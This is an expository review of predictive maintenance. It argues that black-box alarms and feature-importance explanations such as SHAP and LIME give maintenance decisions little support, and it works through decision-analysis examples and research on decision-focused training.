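# Why black-box predictive maintenance models fail to support maintenance decisions, and what explanations operators need

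## From a sensor warning to a repair: the tasks and the people

Predictive maintenance means servicing equipment based on its measured condition and a forecast of when it will fail, instead of after a breakdown or at fixed intervals. Sensors record pressures, temperatures, vibrations and electric currents. Software, today often a neural network, checks the readings for signs of trouble and alerts the people who run the machine. Someone then has to turn the alert into a repair, and that step can go wrong. *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events* (Gama, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a train that entered the workshop because of an alarm in its compressed-air unit. The workshop replaced the wrong part and sent the train back into service, but it had to return a few hours later with the same problem.

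Gama and colleagues call the story "well-known" and give no date, place or source for it, so it can illustrate the problem but is hardly evidence. They also do not say what kind of system raised the alarm, and a simple pressure switch could have led to the same mistake. The alarm seems to have been correct, and it came early enough to bring the train in, but the workshop did not know which part was at fault.

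### Three ways to maintain a machine

GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office on maintaining weapon systems, uses a vehicle tyre to illustrate three approaches to maintenance. Under reactive maintenance, the owner changes the tyre after it fails, which could happen at speed, damage the suspension and injure people. Under preventive maintenance, the owner changes it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Predictive maintenance combines sensor readings with historical data to find a better time to change the tyre, before it bursts but not so early that usable tread is wasted. It also gives the owner time to have a technician ready at a convenient place.

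According to *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025), reactive maintenance needs no planning and little money at the start, but it brings unexpected downtime, costly repairs and safety risks. Maintenance at fixed intervals makes budgets predictable but can lead to too much servicing. Predictive maintenance is meant to reduce unplanned stops and extend the equipment's life, but it requires spending on sensors, computing and analytical skill. One machine may well combine all three strategies. For example, a cheap lamp might be replaced only after it burns out, while the engine is monitored constantly.

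### From an anomaly to a repair plan

"Predicting a failure" can mean several different tasks, and defining a few terms helps to distinguish them. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) defines an anomaly as a significant departure from normal behaviour, a fault as a departure that the equipment's specification does not permit, and a failure as a lasting loss of function.

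The first task, anomaly detection, scores how unusual the current readings are compared with the machine's own past or with a fleet of similar machines. A high score may have a harmless cause, such as unusual use or hot weather, so the next task, fault detection, is to determine whether the deviation is a real problem. Pashami and colleagues show how hard this can be with engine temperatures from heavy vehicles. A vehicle with a misaligned cylinder differs clearly from a healthy fleet working under one set of conditions, but barely differs from a healthy fleet working under other conditions. The Bhattacharyya distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ, drops from 0.058 in the first comparison to 0.002 in the second.

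Fault isolation means finding the component responsible. Engineers have long had aids for this. A 2014 overview by NIST, the US standards institute, describes how the international standard for condition monitoring matches possible faults, such as a blocked air inlet or a leaking seal, with their symptoms. But different faults can produce similar symptoms. Pashami and colleagues write that when isolation goes wrong, workshops replace healthy components, which costs money and does not prevent the coming failure. This happened to the train in the story.

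A technician who knows which component is faulty still needs to know how bad the damage is. Severity estimation, which Pashami and colleagues call fault identification, gives the size of a crack or leak and how it changes over time. This helps determine whether to repair or replace the part, and how soon.

Remaining useful life is the time left before a component can no longer do its job. Many systems make a simpler prediction, which is whether the machine will fail within a set period. The useful period depends on what people must arrange. For air systems in city buses, one research group proposed three months. *A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso, 2022) reports that the Porto metro asked for at least two hours, enough to take a train off the line safely. Forecasts of remaining life are also hard to check, because the only full test is to wait for the component to wear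 out, and most owners intervene before then.

The last task is to choose the repair and schedule it. For a wind turbine, someone has to find the spare part, transport it to the site, assemble a crew and wait until the weather allows people to climb the tower. Hamilton and Ali's *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) also ends its five-stage account of the field with "decision support and action", which involves costs, staff, stock and production schedules. Some software, known as prescriptive maintenance, attempts this stage. Pashami and colleagues doubt that the whole process can often run without people, since much of the relevant context never reaches the software in a usable form.

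| Task | What it yields | Who mainly uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | A score for how unusual the readings are | Operator watching the equipment |
| Fault detection | A yes or no: is this a real problem? | Operator, who may slow or stop the machine |
| Fault isolation | The component responsible | Technician in the workshop |
| Severity estimation | The size of the fault and how it is growing | Technician and maintenance planner |
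| Remaining useful life | A time, or the chance of failure before a date | Maintenance planner or fleet manager |
| Choice and scheduling of the repair | A job with a date, parts and a crew | Maintenance planner, technicians and production staff |

Design engineers are somewhat outside this sequence. They care less about an individual repair than about why a type of component keeps failing and what to change in the next version.

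The international standard for such software, ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (2007), has a similar order. It has six processing blocks, each passing its results to the next: data acquisition, data manipulation, state detection, health assessment, prognostic assessment and advisory generation. The standard expressly does not cover how errors spread from block to block, which is a large omission for anyone who uses the final output. A planner who receives a repair date may be relying on a doubtful forecast, which in turn rests on a guess about the component. The blocks also need more than sensor data. In *State-of-the-art review and synthesis* (2023), the prognostic block takes in expected usage, the maintenance team's schedule and the resources that will be available.

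A single explanation is unlikely to suit all users. Pashami and colleagues suggest that maintenance engineers may want one that refers to the installation's technical drawings, while managers want the likely costs and savings, and company lawyers want to assess liability. Gama and colleagues similarly distinguish local explanations, which concern one alarm and help the workshop staff who must repair the train, from global explanations, which describe the model's overall behaviour and help managers and engineers find the equipment's weak points. They consider global explanations useless for interpreting a particular failure.

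### How an autoencoder raises an alarm

Many of the systems at the start of this chain are black-box models, meaning people cannot follow how they get from input to output. A common type for anomaly detection is the autoencoder, a neural network that copies its input. One half compresses a stretch of sensor readings into a short summary, and the other half rebuilds the readings from it. Engineers train the network on data from normal operation, so it learns to copy normal readings well and tends to do badly with anything else. A poor copy is therefore a sign that the machine has departed from its usual behaviour.

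The measure of a poor copy is the reconstruction error. Gama and colleagues define it as

re = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where n is the number of inputs, xᵢ is the value of one input and x̂ᵢ is the network's copy of it. In words: take the difference for each input, square it, and average the squares. They set the alarm threshold from the errors that the network makes on normal data. The threshold is Q₃ + 3 × IQR, where Q₃ is the value that three quarters of those errors stay below and IQR is the width of the range that holds the middle half. One bad stretch of data does not suffice for an alarm. A filter removes sudden jumps, and only a run of abnormal stretches counts as a sign of failure.

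The average error doesn't show which sensor the copy got wrong. Suppose a machine has three sensors, for pressure, oil temperature and motor current, all on a common scale. If the copy misses only the pressure by 3, the average squared error is 9 / 3 = 3. If it misses only the motor current by 3, the error is also 3. The operator sees the same alarm in both cases, though the technician might need to open a different part of the machine. An engineer can inspect the individual differences before averaging them, which already gives a rough ranking of sensors. Most explanation methods also offer such a ranking.

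### What a feature-importance chart shows

Explainable AI is research on making the outputs of such models understandable. Its most popular type of explanation is feature importance, also called attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the model's output. These numbers are usually shown in a bar chart with one bar per input. A longer bar means a larger contribution, and the bar's direction shows which way the input moved the result, for example towards a longer or shorter remaining life.

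The two dominant methods for explaining a model's predictions are SHAP and LIME. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. LIME makes small changes to the case being explained, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them.

SHAP charts, which show how each input moved a model's prediction, are easy to misread. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026), a study of dairy processing, explains the chart for a single machine record. A negative value meant that the input had moved the prediction towards "normal", relative to the model's average output. It did not mean that the input made the model less accurate; only testing the model without that input could show that. The most decisive input was rms_mag, a measure of signal strength, because the label that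 the model had to predict was itself defined by a threshold on rms_mag. The chart described the model accurately, but a technician would still have to work out which part of the machine was causing the signal.

Feature importance is still widely used in the field. Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024) surveyed 102 articles in a paper also titled *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* and found that SHAP was by far the most used method. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (late 2026) still names SHAP and LIME as the most widely used methods in fault diagnosis, and describes their scores and plots as output for model developers and data scientists. Researchers nevertheless present these outputs to other people. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (2026), on Scania trucks, argues that engineers and fleet managers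 need to understand the reasoning behind each maintenance suggestion, and then supplies feature importance and SHAP values.

Technicians and reliability engineers reasonably want some explanation. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) points out that they learn to think in physical mechanisms, and a neural network whose workings they cannot see gives them little to reason from. The same review adds that nobody has yet established how faster, approximate explanation methods affect operators' confidence.

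### The claim under test

Pashami and colleagues made the sharpest case against this practice. They hold, to begin with, that the value of a predictive maintenance system depends much less on the accuracy of its alarms than on the relevance of the actions that operators take in response. They then list four needs that explanations should serve. Applied to the train with the compressed-air alarm, these would be:

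1. Locating the fault. Which valve, pipe or motor is responsible, and what is wrong with it?
2. Judging its consequences. How long can the train keep running, what else might the fault damage, and how much service would be lost?
3. Making the repair plan. Which repair suits the priorities of the company, and how should drivers use the train until the workshop can take it?
4. Learning why the fault arose. Did usage, design or manufacture cause it, and would a sensor in another place have caught it sooner?

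They write that feature-importance methods "do not address *any* of the needs listed in this section". This sentence ends a passage on decision support that discusses trust, severity and complicated repairs, so it is a little unclear which needs it refers to. The natural reading is that it also covers the four needs, or at least the first three, which bear directly on the repair at hand.

The same paper does not quite keep to this very strong claim. In its section on commercial vehicles, an abnormal engine temperature leads the technician to check the engine parts and the cooling system first, so knowing which signal triggered the alarm helps locate the fault. In the section on a Polish steel plant, the researchers report that SHAP and counterfactual explanations (which state how the input would have to differ for the model to give another output) indicated which features caused the abnormal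 state and so helped to find the root cause. The paper's conclusion softens the claim to "rarely helpful in practice", which is easier to believe and would not be refuted by a single useful chart.

The claim about actions and accuracy has some outside support. GAO, citing the US Defense Department's Inspector General, says predictive maintenance relies partly on maintainers' willingness to act on prompts. Gama and colleagues repeat the claim in almost the same words as Pashami and colleagues, but the two papers share several authors, so they shouldn't count as separate support. Accuracy also affects action, since a false alarm can send a technician to take apart a healthy machine.

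*Explainable Predictive Maintenance* describes itself as a position paper and says that neither researchers nor practitioners agree on which explanations are relevant. Its four industrial cases, on vehicles, metro trains, a steel plant and wind farms, describe models and the features or rules they produced. They do not compare the repairs people chose with and without an explanation. The claim about actions needs evidence on how much a better choice of repair is worth compared with a better alarm. The claim about feature importance needs evidence on what the scores can reveal about a real fault, and on what operators, technicians and planners decide after seeing them.

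## Decision analysis: why an accurate alarm does not settle what to do

Decision analysis can compare the value of a better alarm with the value of a better choice of repair because it expresses both in money. For each action the owner could take, an analyst multiplies the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. The sum is the action's expected cost, or its average cost over many similar cases.

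### An invented compressor

In an invented example, a compressor may have a faulty valve, a faulty oil seal or no fault. Faults are present in 1% of checks. The detector catches 95% of them and falsely alarms on 2% of healthy cases. In 10,000 checks, it gives 95 real alarms from 100 faults and 198 false alarms from 9,900 healthy cases. The probability that an alarm indicates a fault is therefore only 95/293, or about 0.32. Even a 2% false alarm rate produces more false alarms than real ones because healthy cases are so much more common than faults.

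The valve accounts for 60% of faults and the seal for 40%, so after an alarm the probabilities are 0.19 for a valve fault, 0.13 for a seal fault and 0.68 for no fault. A breakdown costs 20,000, a new valve 2,000, a new seal 5,000 and an inspection 500. We assume that a faulty compressor breaks down unless someone replaces the right part, and that an inspection always finds the fault in time. Replacing the valve then costs 2,000, plus 20,000 for a breakdown in the 13% of cases where the seal is at fault, for an average of 4,594.

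The table gives the expected cost of each response to an alarm. The last column is for a better detector, which catches 99% of faults and raises false alarms in only 0.5% of healthy cases, so two in three of its alarms are real.

| Response to the alarm | Original detector | Better detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6,485 | 13,333 |
| Replace the valve | 4,594 | 7,333 |
| Replace the seal | 8,891 | 13,000 |
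| Replace both | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Inspect, then replace the faulty part | 1,538 | 2,633 |

Inspecting first is by far the cheapest response with either detector. Costs per alarm are higher with the better detector only because more of its alarms are real. That detector still does not identify the failing part. The right response also depends on prices that are not available to the detector. If a breakdown cost only 3,000, waiting would be the cheapest response to the same alarm, at about 973 on average.

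We can work out what each improvement is worth by adding up all costs over 10,000 checks, including the cost of breakdowns that follow missed faults. If nobody can inspect, the owner makes whichever repair is cheapest overall, which means replacing only the valve after an alarm from the original detector and both parts after an alarm from the better one.

| Total cost of 10,000 checks | No inspection possible | Inspection after every alarm |
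|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 1,446,000 | 550,500 |
| Better detector | 1,059,500 | 411,050 |

Starting from the top left, the better detector alone saves 386,500, and inspection alone saves 895,500. This agrees with Pashami and colleagues' claim that the relevance of the action matters more than the accuracy of the alarm. But the result depends on there being two parts to confuse. If every fault were in the valve, the better detector would save 369,000 and inspection only 249,500. The claim is therefore most plausible for complex machines, where one alarm can have several causes that need different repairs.

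### What it is worth to know the fault

Suppose the compressor cannot be inspected, perhaps because it is on a train in service. With the original detector, the cheapest repair chosen without knowing the fault costs an average of 4,594 per alarm. An owner who knew the true state would buy a valve in 19% of cases, a seal in 13% and nothing in the rest, at an average cost of 1,038. The difference, 3,556, is the expected value of perfect information.

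Engineers who monitor bridges and other structures use the same idea. *A decision framework for selecting information-transfer strategies in population-based SHM* (2023) defines the value of information as the price a decision-maker would pay to learn something uncertain before choosing. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) applies this idea as a rule to inspect when the value of perfect information exceeds the cost of the inspection. For the compressor, that means comparing 3,556 with 500. Real inspections can miss things, and the same paper notes that an analyst can allow for this by adding a model of inspection errors.

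Operators still need a diagnosis when detection improves. With the better detector, perfect knowledge of the fault is worth 4,867 per alarm, more than with the weaker one. Even with a detector that never erred, it would be worth 3,800.

An explanation of an alarm usually gives only a hint about the faulty part, and a hint is worth less than certainty. With the original detector and no inspection, a hint that points to the right part in 80% of real faults and to a random part when the alarm is false is worth only 183 per alarm. If it points to the valve, the owner replaces the valve, as before. If it points to the seal, waiting is cheapest because the alarm is so doubtful and the seal so expensive. With the better detector, the same hint is worth 1,633. A sensor ranking that usually points to the right part may therefore be of little use if most alarms are false.

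Sources of information also overlap. *System Effects in Identifying Risk-Optimal Data Requirements for Digital Twins of Structures* (2023) estimates what data are worth before an annual maintenance window. In the study's cost units, inspection was worth 0.0332, continuous monitoring 0.0167 and testing 0.0012. Testing added nothing once the owner had either of the other two. If a vendor charges more for data than their expected value, the best choice is to proceed without buying them.

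### When an explanation makes up for lost accuracy

Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball (2025), in *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance*, apply similar reasoning to explainable models. They start with a test of whether it pays to act on alarms at all. Let m be the cost of maintenance and f the cost of a failure. Each real alarm saves f − m and each false alarm wastes m, so acting on every alarm pays only if

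m / f < TP / (TP + FP)

where TP is the number of real alarms and FP the number of false ones. The right-hand side is the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real. For the original compressor detector this is 0.32. Replacing both parts costs 7,000 / 20,000 = 0.35 of a breakdown, so it fails the test, and waiting is indeed cheaper in the table above. If staff inspect before they repair, a false alarm costs only a fraction λ of the maintenance, and FP in the formula becomes λ × FP. With an inspection at 500, the limit rises from 0.32 to 0.87.

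Hughes and colleagues then ask when a less accurate but explainable model can compete with a black box. In published results on engine faults, a neural network had a precision of 0.9986 for one fault, compared with 0.647 for a simple linear model. They calculate that the linear model would match the network if its explanations cut maintenance costs by about 35%. They also simulated 300 components with two sets of forecasts, one more accurate than the other. When maintenance cost half as much as a failure, explanations had to cut maintenance costs by 37% to make up for the lower accuracy. When maintenance cost less than 22% as much as a failure, no explanation could make up for it, because the failures that the weaker model missed were too expensive.

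These percentages are targets, and Hughes and colleagues did not measure how much any explanation saves in a workshop. Their formula also assumes that every real alarm leads to a prevented failure, which leaves out cases like the train whose workshop replaced the wrong part. In the compressor example, nearly three quarters of the value of knowing the fault comes from avoided breakdowns, and the rest from cheaper repairs. The formula may therefore undervalue explanations that locate the fault, especially where failures are expensive.

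### Thirty days, give or take

A forecast of remaining useful life is not enough to settle a decision, although it seems closer to one than an alarm does because it gives a time. In another invented case, a part is forecast to last another 30 days, and its failure would cost 20,000. The workshop has a free service slot on day 20, and making an extra stop today instead would cost 3,000 more.

Suppose first that the forecast has a standard deviation of 3 days and that its errors follow the normal bell curve. The chance of a failure before day 20 is then about 0.04%, which adds an expected cost of roughly 9. The planner should wait for the slot. With a standard deviation of 15 days, the chance is 25% and the expected cost 5,050, so the planner should stop the machine today. The choice flips at a standard deviation of just under 10 days, although the forecast is "30 days" throughout. (The wider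 curve puts 2% of its probability before today, which is impossible for a running machine. Correcting this lowers 5,050 to about 4,700 and does not change the choice.)

Underestimating a part's remaining life wastes some of that life, while overestimating it can lead to a breakdown. Hughes and colleagues point out that a small overestimate may cost more than a much larger underestimate, so the average error can be a misleading measure of a forecast's value.

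Maintenance can cost much less when it is planned from forecasts that give a probability for each day instead of a single number. In *End-to-end predict-and-optimize dynamic predictive maintenance planning integrating prognostics*, Van Oosterom and Mitici simulated battery replacement for a fleet of 25 small electric aircraft over ten years, using laboratory data from 22 batteries. A planned replacement cost 100 and a breakdown cost 1,000. A battery counted as broken down if its capacity fell to 85% of its original value before it was replaced. Planning from single-number forecasts cost 707,120, with 595 breakdowns, while planning from daily probabilities cost 253,210, with 79 breakdowns. A planner with perfect foresight would have spent 170,490.

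That is a saving of 64%, but the single-number method was a weak baseline. It aimed to replace each battery on the day it was forecast to fail, with no safety margin. An experienced planner would probably replace each battery a few days earlier and avoid many of the breakdowns, but would still need to know how wrong the forecast tends to be to choose a sensible margin.

### Letting software choose the plan

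In prescriptive maintenance, software does this calculation. After making a forecast, it searches possible plans for the one with the lowest expected cost, subject to limits such as the size of the workshop.

In the aircraft simulation, the program scheduled each aircraft's battery replacement within the next ten days or postponed it. The hangar could take one aircraft a day. The program made a new plan every morning and committed only to that day's work. On day 51 of one run, three aircraft were due for new batteries on day 52. The program spread them over days 52, 53 and 54, which pushed a fourth aircraft from its preferred day 53 to day 55. By day 53, new readings had changed the preferred days, and the program rearranged the queue. The best date for one aircraft depended on the condition of the others, so it could not be determined from a forecast for that aircraft's battery alone.

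Simpler methods treat one component at a time. Koutas and Straub (2025), in *Leaf It to Renewal*, build a small decision tree at each decision point: replace the component now, or leave it until the next decision. The latest forecast supplies the probabilities on the branches. The aim is to keep down the long-run cost per unit of time,

c∞ = E[C] / E[T]

where E[C] is the average cost of one component's life, including its replacement, and E[T] is the average length of that life. Early replacement avoids breakdowns, which lowers E[C], but it also shortens E[T], so the owner buys components more often. The same method can decide when to order a spare part, by weighing the cost of storing it against the cost of standing idle without it. On simulated data, the resulting rules did about as well as rules tuned on past failures, and they held up much better when there were few failures to learn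 from.

Koutas and Straub also explain why companies often prefer simple rules. Neural networks that learn whole maintenance policies by trial and error often perform best, but they need a lot of data or an accurate simulator, and engineers cannot see why they choose an action. Automating the decision this way would replace the alarm with an instruction, but operators would still not know the reason for it.

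Baranowski and Bauer (2026), in *Optimization of Predictive Maintenance Schedules under Uncertainty*, evaluate complete schedules for several machines against many simulated futures. In their calculations, schedules that combined fixed overhaul dates, usage limits and forecasts of remaining life did substantially better than rules that relied on a single trigger. Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes made only a modest difference, at least with the costs they chose.

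### Training a model on the cost of its decisions

Most forecasting models learn by reducing prediction error, but the owner cares about cost. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) states that better predictions do not in general lead to better decisions.

The simplest remedy is to choose between finished models by their cost. *Cost-Sensitive Learning for Predictive Maintenance* (2018) compared this with choosing by the F1 score, a common accuracy measure that combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught. In one setting, repairing devices only after they failed cost $539,055. The model with the best F1 score raised that cost to $648,749, an increase of about 20%, while the model chosen by cost lowered it to $517,985, a saving of 4%. In four other settings, the model with the best F1 score also cost more than waiting for failures.

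Decision-focused training goes further and trains the network to reduce cost directly. The network makes a forecast, and a planning rule turns it into a maintenance date. The training program calculates what that date would have cost, given when the machine really failed, and subtracts the cost of the best possible date. The difference is called regret, and the program adjusts the network to reduce it. A slightly different forecast usually leads to the same date, so regret stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust the network. Researchers get around this by adding random noise to the forecasts and averaging the results, or by replacing regret with a smoother approximation.

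*Toward Decision-Oriented Prognostics* (Xie, Abdin and Fang, 2025) uses a small constructed example to show that a more accurate forecast does not always lead to a lower-cost decision. Two forecasts with the same 1% error led to decisions with different costs. Raising the error to 2% led to better decisions for both forecasts. The result depended on whether an error moved the chosen date, and in which direction.

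They then tested decision-focused training on simulated aircraft engines from NASA's C-MAPSS dataset, with 80 engines for training and 20 for testing. They used two planning rules. A cost rule picks the service slot with the lowest expected cost. A threshold rule, common in the field, ignores costs and picks the latest slot before which the forecast chance of failure is at most 1%. The table shows their hardest test, which covered the engines' whole lives.

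| Training and planning rule | Average regret | Decisions ending in failure | Average forecast error (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, cost rule | 29.4 | 3.7% | 11.5 |
| Decision-focused training, cost rule | 27.5 | 2.8% | 11.1 |
| Ordinary training, threshold rule | 35.6 | 0.1% | 11.5 |
| Decision-focused training, threshold rule | 27.8 | 2.5% | 16.7 |

Decision-focused training cut regret by 6.6% with the cost rule and by 22% with the threshold rule. Switching from the threshold rule to the cost rule while keeping the ordinary forecasts would have cut regret by about 17%. Most of the 22% reduction therefore came from taking costs into account, which an owner can do without retraining the network. The threshold rule also became cheaper partly because it allowed more failures, 2.5% instead of 0.1%, although it was supposed to permit only 1%.

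Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Focused Predictive Maintenance*, found a similar trade-off on the same engine data. Their method lowered the cost per unit of time by 9.3% and cut the average gap between the planned date and the actual failure from 20.9 cycles to 11.3, but failures before maintenance rose from 5 to 12 in 2,020 test cases from just 20 engines. In the battery simulation, however, decision-focused training reduced breakdowns from 79 to 60 and lowered costs by a further 9%. That network had learned to recommend immediate replacement in a battery's last five days, while the ordinary forecasts often led the planner to wait another day.

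The reported savings are larger for a network that skips the forecast and turns sensor data directly into a maintenance schedule. In *Decision at First Sight*, such a network cut maintenance expenses for fleets of lithium-ion batteries by 22–35% compared with forecasting first and planning afterwards.

Decision-focused training can make a model's output harder to read. With the method of Wang and colleagues, the user has to read an engine's remaining life from the 5% point of the forecast distribution instead of the middle. The model gives the engine only a 5% chance of failing before that point. Read this way, the forecast was nearly as accurate as the ordinary one, with an average error of 7.8 cycles against 7.3. But a technician who relied on the middle value would overestimate how long the engine will last.

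### Writing down what the owner wants

All these methods need someone to state the objective in numbers, and the result can depend heavily on those numbers. In the invented example of a 30-day forecast with a standard deviation of 15 days, stopping today was cheaper because a breakdown cost 20,000. If it cost 10,000, the expected cost of waiting would fall to about 2,525, and waiting for the free slot would be cheaper. Few owners know the cost of a breakdown to within a factor of two, since it may include late deliveries, penalties and damage to other equipment.

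*Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024), which plans inspections of machine tools, suggests asking experts who know the inspection process for the costs and the critical level of wear. *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (2023) scores forecasts by the maintenance costs they lead to, and acknowledges that the scores depend on the costs chosen at the start. A model that ranks first for one company could therefore rank lower for another with the same machines but different costs.

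The cost calculations leave out some consequences. Wang and colleagues note that their cost measure omits other factors that affect the price of preventive maintenance. Koutas and Straub assume that failures are obvious as soon as they happen, and that replacements take no time and leave the component as good as new. These simplifications are reasonable for comparing methods, but they do not hold when a workshop fits a wrong or defective part. Average cost also does not determine how many failures are acceptable. In the engine study, the plan with 12 failures had a lower average cost than the plan with 5, but an airline or a regulator might reject it because of the additional failures alone.

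*Monitoring-Supported Value Generation for Managing Structures and Infrastructure Systems* (2024) describes the potential of structural monitoring systems to support decisions as relatively unexplored. The savings reported above come from calculations on simulated or previously recorded data, with costs that the researchers set. None of these studies followed a maintenance team that used the plans.

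The stated objective is bound to be incomplete, so a planner will sometimes have good reason to override the software's choice, for example when a technician is ill or a customer needs the machine this week. The planner then needs to know how much the change would cost, which a recommended date alone doesn't show. The battery network of van Oosterom and Mitici comes closer because it estimates a cost for each possible replacement day. But it is trained to pick the right day, whether or not the estimated amounts are accurate, so a planner should not treat them as actual costs.

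## What feature importance measures, and what it leaves out

In the compressor example, a hint about the faulty part became valuable once most alarms were real. A feature-importance chart could provide such a hint if its longest bar usually led the technician to the faulty part, which depends on what the bars measure.

### How SHAP divides a forecast

SHAP treats the model's inputs as players in a game and its output as their joint result. The Shapley value of sensor i is

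φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of sensors and the sum runs over every group S of sensors that leaves out i. |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the model's output when only the readings in S are known. The second bracket is the change in output when sensor i joins the group. The first bracket is a weight: the chance that exactly this group comes before i if the sensors join in random order.

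Take an invented model that forecasts a pump's remaining life from its temperature and vibration.

| Known readings | Forecast (days) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Temperature only | 80 |
| Vibration only | 70 |
| Both | 30 |

Adding temperature first lowers the forecast from 100 days to 80. Adding it after vibration lowers the forecast from 70 to 30. The Shapley value of temperature is the average of these two changes, −20 and −40, which is −30. For vibration, the changes are −30 and −50, so its Shapley value is −40. The two values sum to −70, the difference between the forecast of 30 days and the average forecast of 100.

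A neural network cannot run with a reading missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from background data, often the training data, and averages the outputs. The choice of background affects the explanation. Suppose a forecast falls by 2 days for each degree and the machine is at 60 °C. Temperature gets a value of −20 days if the background averages 50 °C, and 0 if it averages 60 °C. The exact formula needs an output for every possible group of sensors, over a million for 20 sensors, so software usually approximates it.

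### How LIME explains a case

LIME does not divide up the output. It estimates how the output responds to changes near the case in question:

1. Make many copies of the case and change the readings in each copy at random.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Give each copy a weight, with larger weights for copies closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted copies.
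5. Report the coefficients of the linear model as the importance of each sensor.

LIME's explanations for two similar machines can differ sharply if the model's behaviour changes between them. Suppose a model forecasts 100 days for any bearing temperature up to 80 °C and subtracts 10 days for each degree above that. It forecasts 100 days for a bearing at 79.5 °C and 95 days for one at 80.5 °C. If LIME varies the temperature by up to half a degree, it gives a slope of 0 for the cooler bearing, which makes temperature seem irrelevant, and −10 days per degree for the warmer one, which makes it seem decisive.

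Both answers describe the model accurately, but they are awkward for an operator comparing the two machines. Varying the temperature more widely helps only partly. If LIME varies it by up to 10 degrees and weights all copies equally, the slopes are about −4.6 and −5.4. These roughly agree, but the model has no such slope at any temperature. LIME also generates the copies randomly, so two runs on the same case can give different slopes.

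Bobek, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Why Industry 5.0 Needs XAI 2.0?*, warn that LIME may explain very similar observations differently and so confuse an operator or maintenance manager. They cite earlier research for this sensitivity and report no case of anyone being confused. Their paper also shares most of its authors with *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, so the two are not independent sources.

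### The model is not the machine

SHAP and LIME explain a model's output. The model learns about the machine only from its training data, which can contain misleading patterns. Suppose operators run worn pumps at reduced load. The records then link low motor current with a short remaining life, and a model trained on them will forecast a shorter life when the current is low. SHAP may correctly show that low current took 15 days off the forecast. If an operator responded by raising the load, the forecast would lengthen, but the pump would wear out sooner.

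SHAP can also mislead people about the model itself. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the background data. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

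Suppose a model's only input is temperature, and it forecasts 80 days at 70 °C against an average forecast of 100. Completeness then fixes the attribution of temperature at −20, whether the forecast rises or falls as the temperature increases past 70 °C. A technician therefore cannot tell from the attribution whether cooling the machine slightly would raise the forecast.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks. For any two ways the output might respond to one input near the current case, a test that uses only the attribution is not guaranteed to tell them apart better than random guessing. They proved this by finding two models that behave differently near the case but have the same attribution, because differences elsewhere compensate.

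This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for a real network than for the models in the proof. The same paper also includes an average result for a very simple family of models, in which the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. The researchers then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images, moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded how the output responded. SHAP did little better than guessing. LIME and the plain gradient (the slope of the output at the case itself) could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

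Attributions do describe linear models correctly, and the gradient is reliable for very small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with the input raised and lowered, which an engineer can easily do with a remaining-life model. This shows how the forecast responds, but for the worn pumps, following the result would still mean increasing the load.

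### Sensors, symptoms and components

Each bar in a feature importance chart represents a sensor, but technicians repair or replace components. The sensor with the longest bar may be far from the faulty component. In a machine with automatic cooling, for example, a clogged radiator may leave the temperature unchanged because the controller speeds up the coolant pump. The pump's speed is then the most unusual reading, even though the pump is healthy.

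Feature importance can point to the cause of a fault when a sensor sits close to that cause. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) ranked variables by their contribution to the reconstruction error in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a standard test. When a fault changed the inlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water, one variable contributed far more than the rest, and it matched the fault. This result covers only one fault at one moment. Some operators have also rated signal contributions highly in interviews.

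Other systems add the missing link between signals and equipment by hand. In *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022), the autoencoder does not learn this link. The software selects the signals with the largest reconstruction errors, and a look-up table matches them with a subsystem.

Another approach is to model the equipment's effects directly. *LaplaceDiag* (Niggemann, 2026) does this because a fault's effects can appear in measurements elsewhere in the plant. The method learns from healthy data how each pump's commands change the levels in a set of tanks. It then estimates these effects again from current data and flags a pump whose effect has changed. It singled out the faulty pump in 113 of 120 simulated recordings in which one of two pumps had lost 40% or 60% of its effectiveness.

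Three comparison methods measured how well each pump's normal effect could explain the errors in the predicted tank levels. They identified only the faulty pump in 57, 70 and 89 recordings. They never identified only the healthy pump, and otherwise they mostly kept both pumps as possible causes. Even the best result does not show which repair is needed. Niggemann notes that distinguishing a damaged pump from increased resistance in the pipes requires physical evidence.

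### How errors spread across correlated sensors

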